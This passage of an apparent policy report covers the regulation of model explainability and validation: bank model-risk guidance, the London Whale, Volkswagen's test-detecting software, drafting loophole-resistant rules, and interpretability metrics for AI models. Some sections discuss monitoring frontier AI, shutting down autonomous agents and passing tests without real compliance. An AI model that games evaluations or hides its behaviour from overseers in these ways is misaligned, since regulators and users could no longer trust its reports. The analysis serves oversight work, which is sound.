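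### What companies send, and where generic text is enough

There is little evidence on what people receive when they ask for information, and most of it is discouraging. In the first half of 2017, before the GDPR applied, researchers sent access requests to about 60 online services and found that most handled them inadequately. Later, ten volunteers filed four or five requests each under the GDPR and encountered non-compliance and poor replies. Both studies concerned personal data in general. The closest evidence on automated decisions comes from insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, who asked 26 insurers how they set premiums. The replies had shortcomings and omissions, and differences between the language versions of the GDPR may have contributed. The CJEU has since ruled that the translations of "meaningful" complement one another.

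These exercises were small and took place before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, so companies may do better now. They also relied on the companies' own replies, which can show that an explanation is incomplete but rarely that it is false.

Generic text will probably always be enough for the notices under Articles 13 and 14, because a company cannot explain a decision it has not yet made. Article 86 applies after the decision, but a firm might still give a generic explanation. It might describe the AI system's role as "ranking applications for a recruiter's review" and the main elements of the decision as "qualifications and experience", and send the same two phrases to every rejected applicant. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. The requirement for explanations to be "meaningful" counts against it, but the Act sets no test that such a letter would fail.

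Requests under Article 15 of the GDPR are harder to satisfy with a standard letter, since a company must now describe what it did with the person's data. Sending the same letter to every applicant would be a poor answer, and a false answer would breach the law. Article 22's ban on certain solely automated decisions is stricter, because a company without a valid exception cannot cure the breach with any explanation. The CJEU has also held that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it.

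Enforcement is slow, however. CK won a final judgment in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

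## Validation of bank models under supervisory guidance

An applicant who asks for an explanation learns about one decision after it has been made. American bank supervisors have focused on the model itself, which they expect a bank to examine before relying on it. For fifteen years, their main statement on this was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

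SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. It applied to credit scorecards, bond valuation formulas and forecasts of recession losses, whether the bank built or bought them. The guidance was not law, but examiners used it to judge banks. An examiner who found a serious weakness could issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand that the bank fix it.

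### Inventory, effective challenge and validation

Banks were supposed to keep an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired. A supervisor cannot ask about a model that nobody has listed, and someone has to see models together to notice that they share a bad assumption, such as one about house prices.

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was guided by the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should be separate from the people who built the model, able to do the mathematics, and senior or well supported enough for management to act on their findings.

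Validation had three parts. Evaluating conceptual soundness meant checking the model's design, its choice of variables and the evidence behind them. Ongoing monitoring meant checking whether the model still suited the bank's products, customers and markets. Outcomes analysis meant comparing the model's forecasts with what happened. The bank was also to review, at least once a year, whether each model still worked and whether its existing validation was enough.

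### One credit model, from development to review

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a new credit card customer will default within a year. The developers write down this purpose, which rules out using the model for mortgages. They train it on accounts opened from 2021 to 2023, test it on accounts from 2024, and enter it in the bank's model inventory.

A validator who had no part in building the model then examines its conceptual soundness. She plots how the predicted risk changes as she varies one input at a time. Risk rises with the number of recent applications for credit, as any lender would expect, but after ten applications it starts to fall. In the training data, she finds that the bank had accepted only 70 people with more than ten applications. A loan officer had approved each of them by hand because they had large savings, and nearly all of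 them repaid. The model learned that many applications are a good sign, and once it replaces the loan officers, nobody will check for savings.

The test on the 2024 accounts could not have revealed this, because the same officers had chosen those customers. The validator asks the developers to constrain the model so that risk never falls as applications rise. The developers object that the constraint makes the model slightly less accurate on the test data. If the validator has real influence, the bank does not launch the model until the validator and developers resolve the disagreement.

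Defaults take months to appear, so after the launch the bank monitors the applicants first. Six months later it starts advertising on a price-comparison website, and the new applicants have much shorter credit histories than the people in the training data. This difference is a warning that the forecasts may be inaccurate, well before losses could confirm it. After a year, the bank can compare forecasts with results.

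| Risk band | Accounts | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 480 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 3% | 900 | 890 |
| High | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.3% | 2,300 | 2,330 |

The total is almost exactly right, but the model overstates the risk of the safest customers and understates that of the riskiest, in both cases by 20% of the forecast. Chance is unlikely to explain these errors. If defaults were independent, the number in the high band would typically vary by about √(10,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 27, but it exceeds the forecast by 160. Defaults are not independent, since a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a sensible bank allows a wider margin. If the bank had set the margin at 15% beforehand, the model would fail in two bands and the bank would have to adjust or rebuild it.

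Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what actually happened. A firm cannot pass it with a well-written report, so it provides stronger evidence than any of the explanation duties discussed so far. But it covers only the people the bank accepted, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly turns away good customers could therefore still match the recorded outcomes perfectly. Outcomes analysis also doesn't reveal a model's reasons, so it could miss a model that predicts defaults very well by using postcode as a stand-in for race.

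### The London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan approved a badly flawed risk model. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. Rival traders nicknamed one of its London traders the London Whale. That month the office was breaching its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. At the end of the month the bank's model review group approved a new model for calculating the figure, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. The traders kept adding to their positions, which eventually lost more than $6 billion.

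In course slides, Osterrieder sums up the case as traders modifying a model to reduce their reported risk. JPMorgan's own inquiry, published in January 2013, explained more fully how the model passed review. The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results that the investment office supplied. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

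The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the answer should have been 10/105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%. This made market movements look half as large as they were and lowered the reported risk. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average value at risk for the office from $67 million to $129 million.

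JPMorgan had a separate review group and a formal approval process, so on paper it had much of what the guidance recommended. Comparing the new figures with the old ones would have taken little work and raised an obvious question. In its 2011 guidance, the OCC had described a motive for not asking it, observing that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them. The review group also worked for the bank, which the new model had brought back within its limit.

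Outside supervision didn't help either, although the OCC had dozens of examiners stationed at JPMorgan. A Senate inquiry in 2013 found that the agency had failed to question a new model that sharply lowered the portfolio's apparent risk. Regulators in the United States and Britain later fined the bank about $920 million. The case shows that a review can follow the procedure and miss a large error, but not how often this happens. It became public because the loss was so large, while reviews that stop bad models go unreported.

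### Examiners' findings and the cost of compliance

There is little public evidence on how well SR 11-7 worked in general. Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often examiners criticised a validation or what the bank then changed. When the agencies replaced the guidance in 2026, neither the new text nor the bulletins announcing it included figures on the old guidance's costs or the problems it had helped catch.

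The annual review gives the clearest sign of box-ticking. SR 11-7 asked banks to check each year whether a model still worked and whether its validation was sufficient, which is less work than validating it again. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models every year. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the agency was correcting misinterpretations of the guidance and told examiners not to criticise a bank solely for how often it validated. Presumably some small banks had been repeating validations because a year had passed, whether or not the model had changed.

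The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was about 21 pages long, but the manual that examiners later used to review banks' models, the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, ran to more than 100. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of compliance products, complained on its blog that examiners had spent more than a decade applying prescriptive rules written for credit scorecards and interest-rate calculators. The vendor's commercial interest makes it a weak source, but the complaint is plausible. Although SR 11-7 left most methods open, a bank facing an examination will probably prepare for whatever is in the examiner's manual.

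### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An OCC (2026) news release presented the change as part of an effort to reduce "unnecessary burden". The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation, and bought-in models still count. Most of the changes give banks more discretion:

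- The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also fall within it.
- The annual review is gone, and the timing of validation depends on the model and its use.
- An inventory is now "common industry practice", where the old text said that banks should have one.
- A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it takes extra care with the model's limitations.
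- A bank may classify a model as immaterial and do little more than keep track of it.

The definition of a model is also narrower, excluding simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still qualify because it rested on statistical theory, but an arithmetic error in a spreadsheet contributed to its failure.

The largest change is the agencies' statement that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states instead that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Under either wording, to criticize a bank for not validating an important model, an examiner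 now has to show that the omission is unsafe or breaks a law.

Bank examiners may now find it harder to issue supervisory criticism. In September 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice and sets standards for issuing matters requiring attention, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

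SR 26-2 is also more realistic about machine learning than its 2011 predecessor, which called for a model's design to be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. That standard suits a model that economists derived from a theory of borrowing, but a machine learning model fitted to thousands of variables has no such theory behind it. SR 26-2 therefore states that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than reviewing the theory.

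This is a reasonable substitution, but the agencies do not define an interpretability measure or ask how accurate one is. The validator's plot in the credit card example would count as one, and it exposed the fault. A bar chart like the one in the hiring example would also count, but it would show only that the number of recent applications matters. Benchmarking has a similar weakness, because another model trained on the same customers could easily have learned the same thing.

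### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 still applies to ordinary machine-learning models, but a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to work out suitable controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised them for this. The gap is awkward because people understand these models least. The OCC's spring risk report listed lack of explainability and still-evolving validation methods among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

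As a first step toward filling the gap, the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the request was still only a plan in June, and it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology. The agencies also have answers to an earlier request, issued in March 2021, which asked banks how they used and governed AI and whether they needed clearer rules, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning*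 (2021).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence" under an executive order. It suggests sorting uses into four risk tiers, based partly on explainability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as credit refusal notices. This definition is practical, but the rationale, like a reason code, could still be false.

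According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework also recognises that validating a model once may not be enough if its outputs vary or an update changes its behaviour. But it creates no new duties. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that no tier has fixed controls.

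Examiners' questions may matter more than the text of the guidance. In October 2026, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, said that the three agencies were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions and how they could shut down autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say what happens to a bank that answers badly.

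### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have moved in the other direction. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Like SR 11-7, it calls for a model inventory and independent validation, but it also calls for banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk and to assess themselves against its principles every year. It does not exclude generative AI. When a bank rates an AI model's complexity, it can consider how hard the model is to interpret, and a higher rating brings closer scrutiny.

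Canada's Guideline E-23, which the financial regulator finalised in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of any size and explicitly covers AI. The guideline sets out principles for managing models over their whole life, in proportion to their risk. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) overstates this by describing the guideline as a deadline for firms to prove how their AI makes decisions. Neither country prescribes a test that an explanation has to pass.

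Rating opaque models as riskier gives a bank a reason to choose a simpler one, without requiring anyone to explain what they cannot. The weakness is that banks rate their own models, so a bank that is confident in a poor explanation will rate its model as easy to interpret and then examine it less.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Much of this could apply to the developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer can list its models, including those it uses only internally, and state what each is for. It can set thresholds before testing, so that nobody adjusts them after seeing the results. It can compare a new model with the old one and ask why a risk figure has halved. Effective challenge is also relevant, since its three conditions apply to any review of a technical product by its makers' colleagues.

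Validating a model for its purpose is harder to transfer to general-purpose AI. The credit card model had one job, so the validator could define good performance. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and operates other software, often for companies the developer knows little about, so validating it for one use may provide almost no evidence about how well it performs in another.

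Outcomes analysis is the part of bank model validation that transfers least well to frontier AI. Banks see thousands of defaults a year and have records from several recessions, while the failures that worry people most in frontier AI are rare or have never happened. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles millions of requests a day could fail thousands of times a day. Developers do have one advantage over banks, since they can run a model on situations that have not yet occurred and repeat the test as often as their budget allows.

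Supervisors of AI companies would also start from a much weaker position. The OCC had dozens of people inside JPMorgan, with a legal right to see its records, and still missed the faulty model. No American law appears to place resident examiners in an AI company.

These differences make interpretability more important for frontier AI developers than for banks. A bank that misunderstands its credit model will usually discover the mistake within a year or two, through losses it can survive. A frontier developer that accepts a wrong account of its model may not find out until the model causes serious harm.

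## Rules that name methods and rules that name results

The American bank guidance mostly told banks to plan and review their own use of models. A legislature that wants developers to understand their AI systems could instead name the methods they must use or the results they must achieve. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has compared these kinds of rules for more than twenty years.

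Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern. A prescriptive rule, which they call "technology-based", governs what the firm does by naming the method or steps it must use. A performance-based rule governs the output by naming a result, and leaves the method open. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the firm to identify its own risks and decide how to control them. For a meat factory, the three might be a minimum cooking temperature, a limit on bacteria in the finished product, and a duty to work out where contamination could happen and plan against it.

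The seller of the hiring software in the earlier example could face the same interpretability duty in any of these forms:

- **Prescriptive:** the seller must calculate Shapley values for 1,000 applications and publish the ten inputs with the highest averages.
- **Performance-based:** recruiters who have read the seller's explanation must correctly predict whether the software will shortlist an applicant in at least 80% of new cases.
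- **Management-based:** the seller must write a plan for finding out how its software ranks applicants, follow the plan and review it every year.

### When each kind suits a regulator

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between the three on how easily the regulator can measure the result, and on how similar firms are and how stable they are over time. Prescriptive rules suit an industry whose firms do similar things with stable technology, because the regulator can find one good method for all of them. Performance-based rules suit results that are easy to measure, such as the emissions from a chimney. Management-based rules have the strongest case when results are hard to measure and firms vary a great deal, since each firm knows its own risks better than an inspector does.

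Because AI developers vary greatly and often change their methods, Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour management-based rules for AI and call fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic. They consider the technology too varied and changeable for prescriptive rules, according to *The Future of AI Regulation* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2025), a press release about their paper.

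That is a good argument against prescribing methods. The argument against prescribing results is weaker, because it depends on whether anyone can measure understanding. A regulator doesn't have to measure all of it, and the three kinds of rule can work together. For instance, the US Department of Agriculture requires meat plants to plan for contamination and also tests samples against limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

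### Lists of methods

A legislature that listed approved methods in 2018 would probably have chosen input attribution. It could not have listed sparse autoencoders for language models, which became popular around 2023. Amending a statute can take years, and in the meantime a firm that must pay for the listed method has less reason to look for a better one.

Lists of methods also reward the form of an analysis. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) come close to producing such a list in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method names only inputs that influenced the output and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They then identified which properties each article of the AI Act requires, gave optional or partial requirements less weight, and averaged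 the ratings into a "compliance score" between 0 and 1. SHAP, the popular software method for calculating Shapley values, scored highest for every article they examined.

For example, on Article 86, the right of affected people to an explanation, SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness to the model, 0.8 for robustness (4 out of 5) and 0.6 for brevity (3 out of 5), an average of 0.80.

That number describes SHAP in general, so it would be the same for any model and any firm. A method that scores 0.80 could have produced both of the conflicting letters in the earlier credit example. The seller of the hiring software could add the score to its forty-page report without learning anything about employment gaps.

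Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores are not proof of compliance and are based on the assumption that the methods are implemented carefully. The ratings are also rough. ChatGPT drafted them, the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature, and each rating is meaningful only relative to the other nine methods. The scores could help an engineer choose a tool, but a regulator who adopted them as a standard would be approving the choice of tool rather than the explanation it produces.

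### Results that nobody could measure

New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. It required outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders decide how. Many fixed cladding directly over untreated timber, with no gap for water to drain away. An inspector looking at a new house could not tell whether its walls would leak in five years, and by the time the timber rotted, thousands of similar houses had been built.

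The failure in New Zealand affected up to nearly 90,000 buildings, according to Coglianese's essay *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of $11.3 billion for the financial liability and notes that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based legislation. New Zealand replaced the regime in 2004. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new one as more conservative but still performance-based, so the government evidently did not conclude that naming results was itself a mistake.

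Like the rule about walls, a law that requires an AI system to be "understood" or "sufficiently transparent" names a result that an inspector cannot check on the day the product goes on sale.

The American limit on nitrogen oxides from cars named a result, but regulators measured that result only in a standard laboratory test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars apparently detected when a car was connected to the test equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the limit implied. The company evaded the standard for seven years, until a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, and a $14.7 billion judgment followed.

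*The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes how the Environmental Protection Agency tested heavy truck engines in the 1990s. The agency ran the engines under more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve responsiveness, increasing emissions. The manufacturers disputed the allegation but agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at the time.

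A test can miss dangers even if nobody cheats. American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man. The air bags passed and protected many people, but they killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

An interpretability test could fail in the same ways. If a firm knows which cases the regulator will use, it can write explanations that work for those cases. If nobody in those cases has an employment gap, an explanation that ignores employment gaps will pass. The regulator therefore needs to choose new cases each time, keep them secret until the test, and include the kinds of people the system is most likely to treat badly.

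### Plans that nobody uses

American food safety rules from the 1990s require processors to identify hazards, set limits at critical points in production and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and that on about half of those visits the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector only reviewed paperwork. They also report that three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated them.

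Having more inspectors did not solve the problem. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant it regulated, but they were used to examining carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

Planning rules can work if firms gain from what they discover. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but does not make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified, perhaps because using fewer chemicals saved them money. AI developers might benefit from interpretability work that helps them fix bugs. But they have much less to gain from discovering a fault that would delay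 a profitable product.

Coglianese and Lazer show how a rule can discourage firms from looking for improvements. Suppose a firm thinks that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would earn it $1 million, and a 10% chance of revealing one that would cost it $2 million and benefit only the public. If the firm can ignore the costly change, its expected gain from planning is $100,000, so it will plan as long as planning costs less than that. If the regulator will force it to make any change it discovers, it expects to lose $100,000 and will prefer not to look.

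A law that required developers to fix every fault their interpretability researchers found, but not to employ such researchers, would discourage developers from looking for faults. New York's RAISE Act has a mild version of this problem, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish but can leave interpretability out of them. The remedy is to require both investigation and repair, and to employ regulators who can tell a serious investigation from a superficial one.

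### An attempt to write a better rule

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tested whether a small team could write an explainability policy that was hard to evade. They paired two undergraduates for ten weeks, one in sociology and one in computer science, each advised by a doctoral student and a professor. Every week for seven weeks, the sociology student drafted a policy. The computer science student then tried to comply with it, using models that predicted outcomes such as sepsis, heart disease and loan defaults. She often built a deliberately bad model or explanation that still satisfied the text, to show the team the loopholes.

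One early draft required medical AI tools to display a plain-language account of their "step-by-step decision-making process", but the team could not say which explanations would comply. Another required developers to disclose how they scored "confidence", but the engineers could not tell whether this meant the model's confidence in its prediction, a score from the explanation tool or the model's overall accuracy. The next version relied on "industry best practices", but no agreed practices existed, and the team dropped the idea. A limit of three lines of 12-point type, meant to prevent long and unreadable explanations, left too little space for a useful one.

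Later drafts named the purpose of an explanation and the people it was for. By week seven, the policy required developers to describe how the tool made decisions in language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, say when it worked best, give an example of misuse, and explain individual decisions. The team had also realised that technical charts could not show whether readers understood an explanation, and that developers would need to test explanations on people. The draft still did not require evidence that the explanations worked.

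The experiment was small, with one team, public datasets and no company that stood to lose money, and the researchers did not recommend any single draft. They were encouraged that the team could spot bad explanations before its members agreed on what a good one was. This may not carry over to real firms, because a compliance department would write something more polished than the deliberately bad explanations in the experiment. One of those said that age was important to a sepsis model only for people over 50, which sounds odd to almost anyone.

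The method is still worth copying. Before adopting a rule, a regulator could pay a few engineers to comply with the draft as badly as possible. This would cost far less than enforcing a rule full of loopholes.

### Three results a rule could measure

**Prediction.** An explanation should help people predict what the system will do with inputs they have not seen. To test this, a regulator could show two groups of recruiters the same 20 applications and the software's decisions on them, and give only one group the seller's explanation. Both groups would then predict the decisions on 50 new applications. The result is

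gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Comparing recruiters' scores with and without the explanation matters because the performance-based duty at the start of this section has a loophole. If the software rejects 80% of applicants, a recruiter who always guesses "reject" will be right 80% of the time, so an empty explanation will satisfy the duty. If recruiters score 86% with the explanation and 84% without it, the gain is only two percentage points.

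The regulator could also include pairs of new applications that are identical except for an employment gap. Recruiters who had read only the seller's bar chart would probably not predict that the gap lowers the ranking, while those who had read an accurate explanation would. Asking recruiters whether they found the explanation helpful would be a poor substitute for this test, since Nahar and colleagues cite studies in which people misread explanations or trusted them too much.

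Prediction tests have limits. Nobody can predict a chatbot's long answer word for word, so people would have to predict some property of it, such as whether it tells the user to see a doctor. They might predict ordinary behaviour well but miss a rare and dangerous exception. A bad system can also be easy to predict, as software that rejects everybody without a degree would be. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives a similar example from medicine packaging. Early child-resistant containers met their standard but were so hard to open that many adults left them open, which put children at greater risk. A prediction test therefore has to accompany tests of the system's fairness and safety.

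The regulator could count how many of a system's faults the firm's analysis finds, or how many it finds among faults that testers planted. Because a firm can find a fault without fixing it, the regulator would also count how many wrong outputs the firm corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Without the last count, a firm whose medical software misses emergencies could get a perfect score by making the software label every case an emergency.

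A regulator could test whether interpretability tools improve on the same work done without them. Two teams would get the same model, time and budget, but only one would get the tools. In the hiring example, altering applicants' employment dates would expose the fault, so requiring a study of the model's activations would waste money. The regulator's aim is to find the fault, so a firm should be free to use a cheaper method that finds it.

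### A clinical model and the 53-point gap

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured error correction directly. It used 400 medical cases, half written by a doctor and half taken from real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Of the 400 cases, 144 contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open language model, read each case and gave advice in its own words. It detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

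Basu and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations to separate hazardous cases from benign ones. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one. They subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and call the result a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

The gap is probably much smaller than reported. An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. Accuracy can be compared directly, and the probe classified 96% of the cases correctly while the model classified 70%, a gap of 26 points. The reported detection rate was also too low, because the program that read the model's answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program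 raised the rate to 73%, which cut the gap as originally calculated to 25 points.

The probe may not have been detecting medical knowledge either. The doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. Someone who labelled every doctor-written case hazardous and the rest benign would be right 80% of the time without any medical judgement. A probe on the model's earliest layer, where the text has barely been processed, was already 95.5% accurate, so much of the signal may lie in the wording of the cases.

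The correction attempts are more informative. Basu and colleagues altered activations in Qwen and in Steerling-8B, a model that computes through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that people can turn up or down. The table gives the strongest setting they highlighted for each approach. The Steerling results cover only the doctor-written cases.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
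|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Randomly chosen concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activations at one layer, moved towards those of detected hazards (activation patching) | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| A similar change at the next layer, at greater strength | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

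Without the random comparison, changing the hazard-related concepts might look like a partial success. The sparse autoencoder analysis would also satisfy a prescriptive rule. It yielded 3,695 features with a statistically significant link to hazards, enough to fill a long report, but adjusting the top 20 changed none of the model's detections. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 activations and acknowledge that a larger autoencoder might do better.

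The last approach in the table did best, but it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected, and even that result may overstate how well it works. The researchers calculated the change from the same 144 hazardous cases on which they tested it. They also ran out of computing time to compare it with a random change at that strength, although it clearly beat a random one at half the strength. The published results do not include how many benign cases the altered models wrongly treated as hazards. The study covers only two small models and one task, so it does not establish that interpretability cannot correct errors in general.

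Basu and colleagues want regulators to require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. They also suggest leaving the model unaltered and using a probe as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a person. A regulator could test the alarm by giving two groups of nurses the same real patient messages, with the alarm for only one group. It could then count the hazards each group missed and the harmless messages each group escalated.

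## Reporting coverage, reconstruction error and failure rates

Figures from a study of a model's internals are less familiar than a count of the hazards that nurses miss with and without an alarm. If a developer reported that an analysis "accounts for 96% of the model's performance", few readers could judge whether 96% is good. An honest disclosure would state how much of the model the analysis covers, what it leaves out and how often its findings are wrong. Researchers have measures for all of these, but a firm can usually find a version that makes its results look good.

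### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

The most direct measure of what a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

As before, *h* is the real list of activations and *ĥ* is the copy. The average list is *h̄*, and the sums run over every word fragment in a test text. An FVU of 0 means the copy is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always giving the average.

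FVU treats large variations in the activations as more important than small ones, but the model may depend heavily on a small one. Analysts therefore also put the copy into the model in place of the real activations and measure how the output changes. They usually track the model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. Lower is better. The share of performance that survives is called loss recovered:

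loss recovered = (L_removed − L_copy) / (L_removed − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, L_copy is the loss with the copy in place, and L_removed is the loss when the analyst sets the activations at that point to zero.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.4 when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activations, and rises to 12 when the analyst removes the activations. The loss recovered is then (12 − 2.4) / (12 − 2.0), or 96%.

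That score is high mainly because removing the activations raises the loss so far, to 12. Giving equal probability to each of 50,000 word fragments would produce a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8, so removing the activations makes this model worse than blind guessing. Almost any copy scores well against that baseline. Even one that doubled the loss to 4.0 would score 80%.

The rise of 0.4 is more worrying. The model's typical probability for the correct next fragment falls by about a third, from about 13.5% to 9.1%. A developer can also compare the rise with its own smaller models. If each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by 0.2, a model trained with a hundredth of the computation would have a loss 0.4 higher. An analyst who correctly labelled every feature in the copy would then have explained something about as capable as that much weaker model. The abilities that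 concern a regulator most could be among those the copy has lost.

In 2024, OpenAI published results from an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them raised GPT-4's loss to roughly that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

The table shows four ways to report results for the invented autoencoder. The second row assumes that the loss is 5.0 when the analyst replaces the activations with their average rather than with zero.

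| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, compared with zero activations | (12 − 2.4) / (12 − 2.0) | 96% |
| Loss recovered, compared with average activations | (5.0 − 2.4) / (5.0 − 2.0) | 87% |
| Typical probability of the correct fragment, compared with the original model | e^(−0.4) | 67% |
| Training computation of a model with the same loss, compared with the original | 0.1^(0.4 / 0.2) | 1% |

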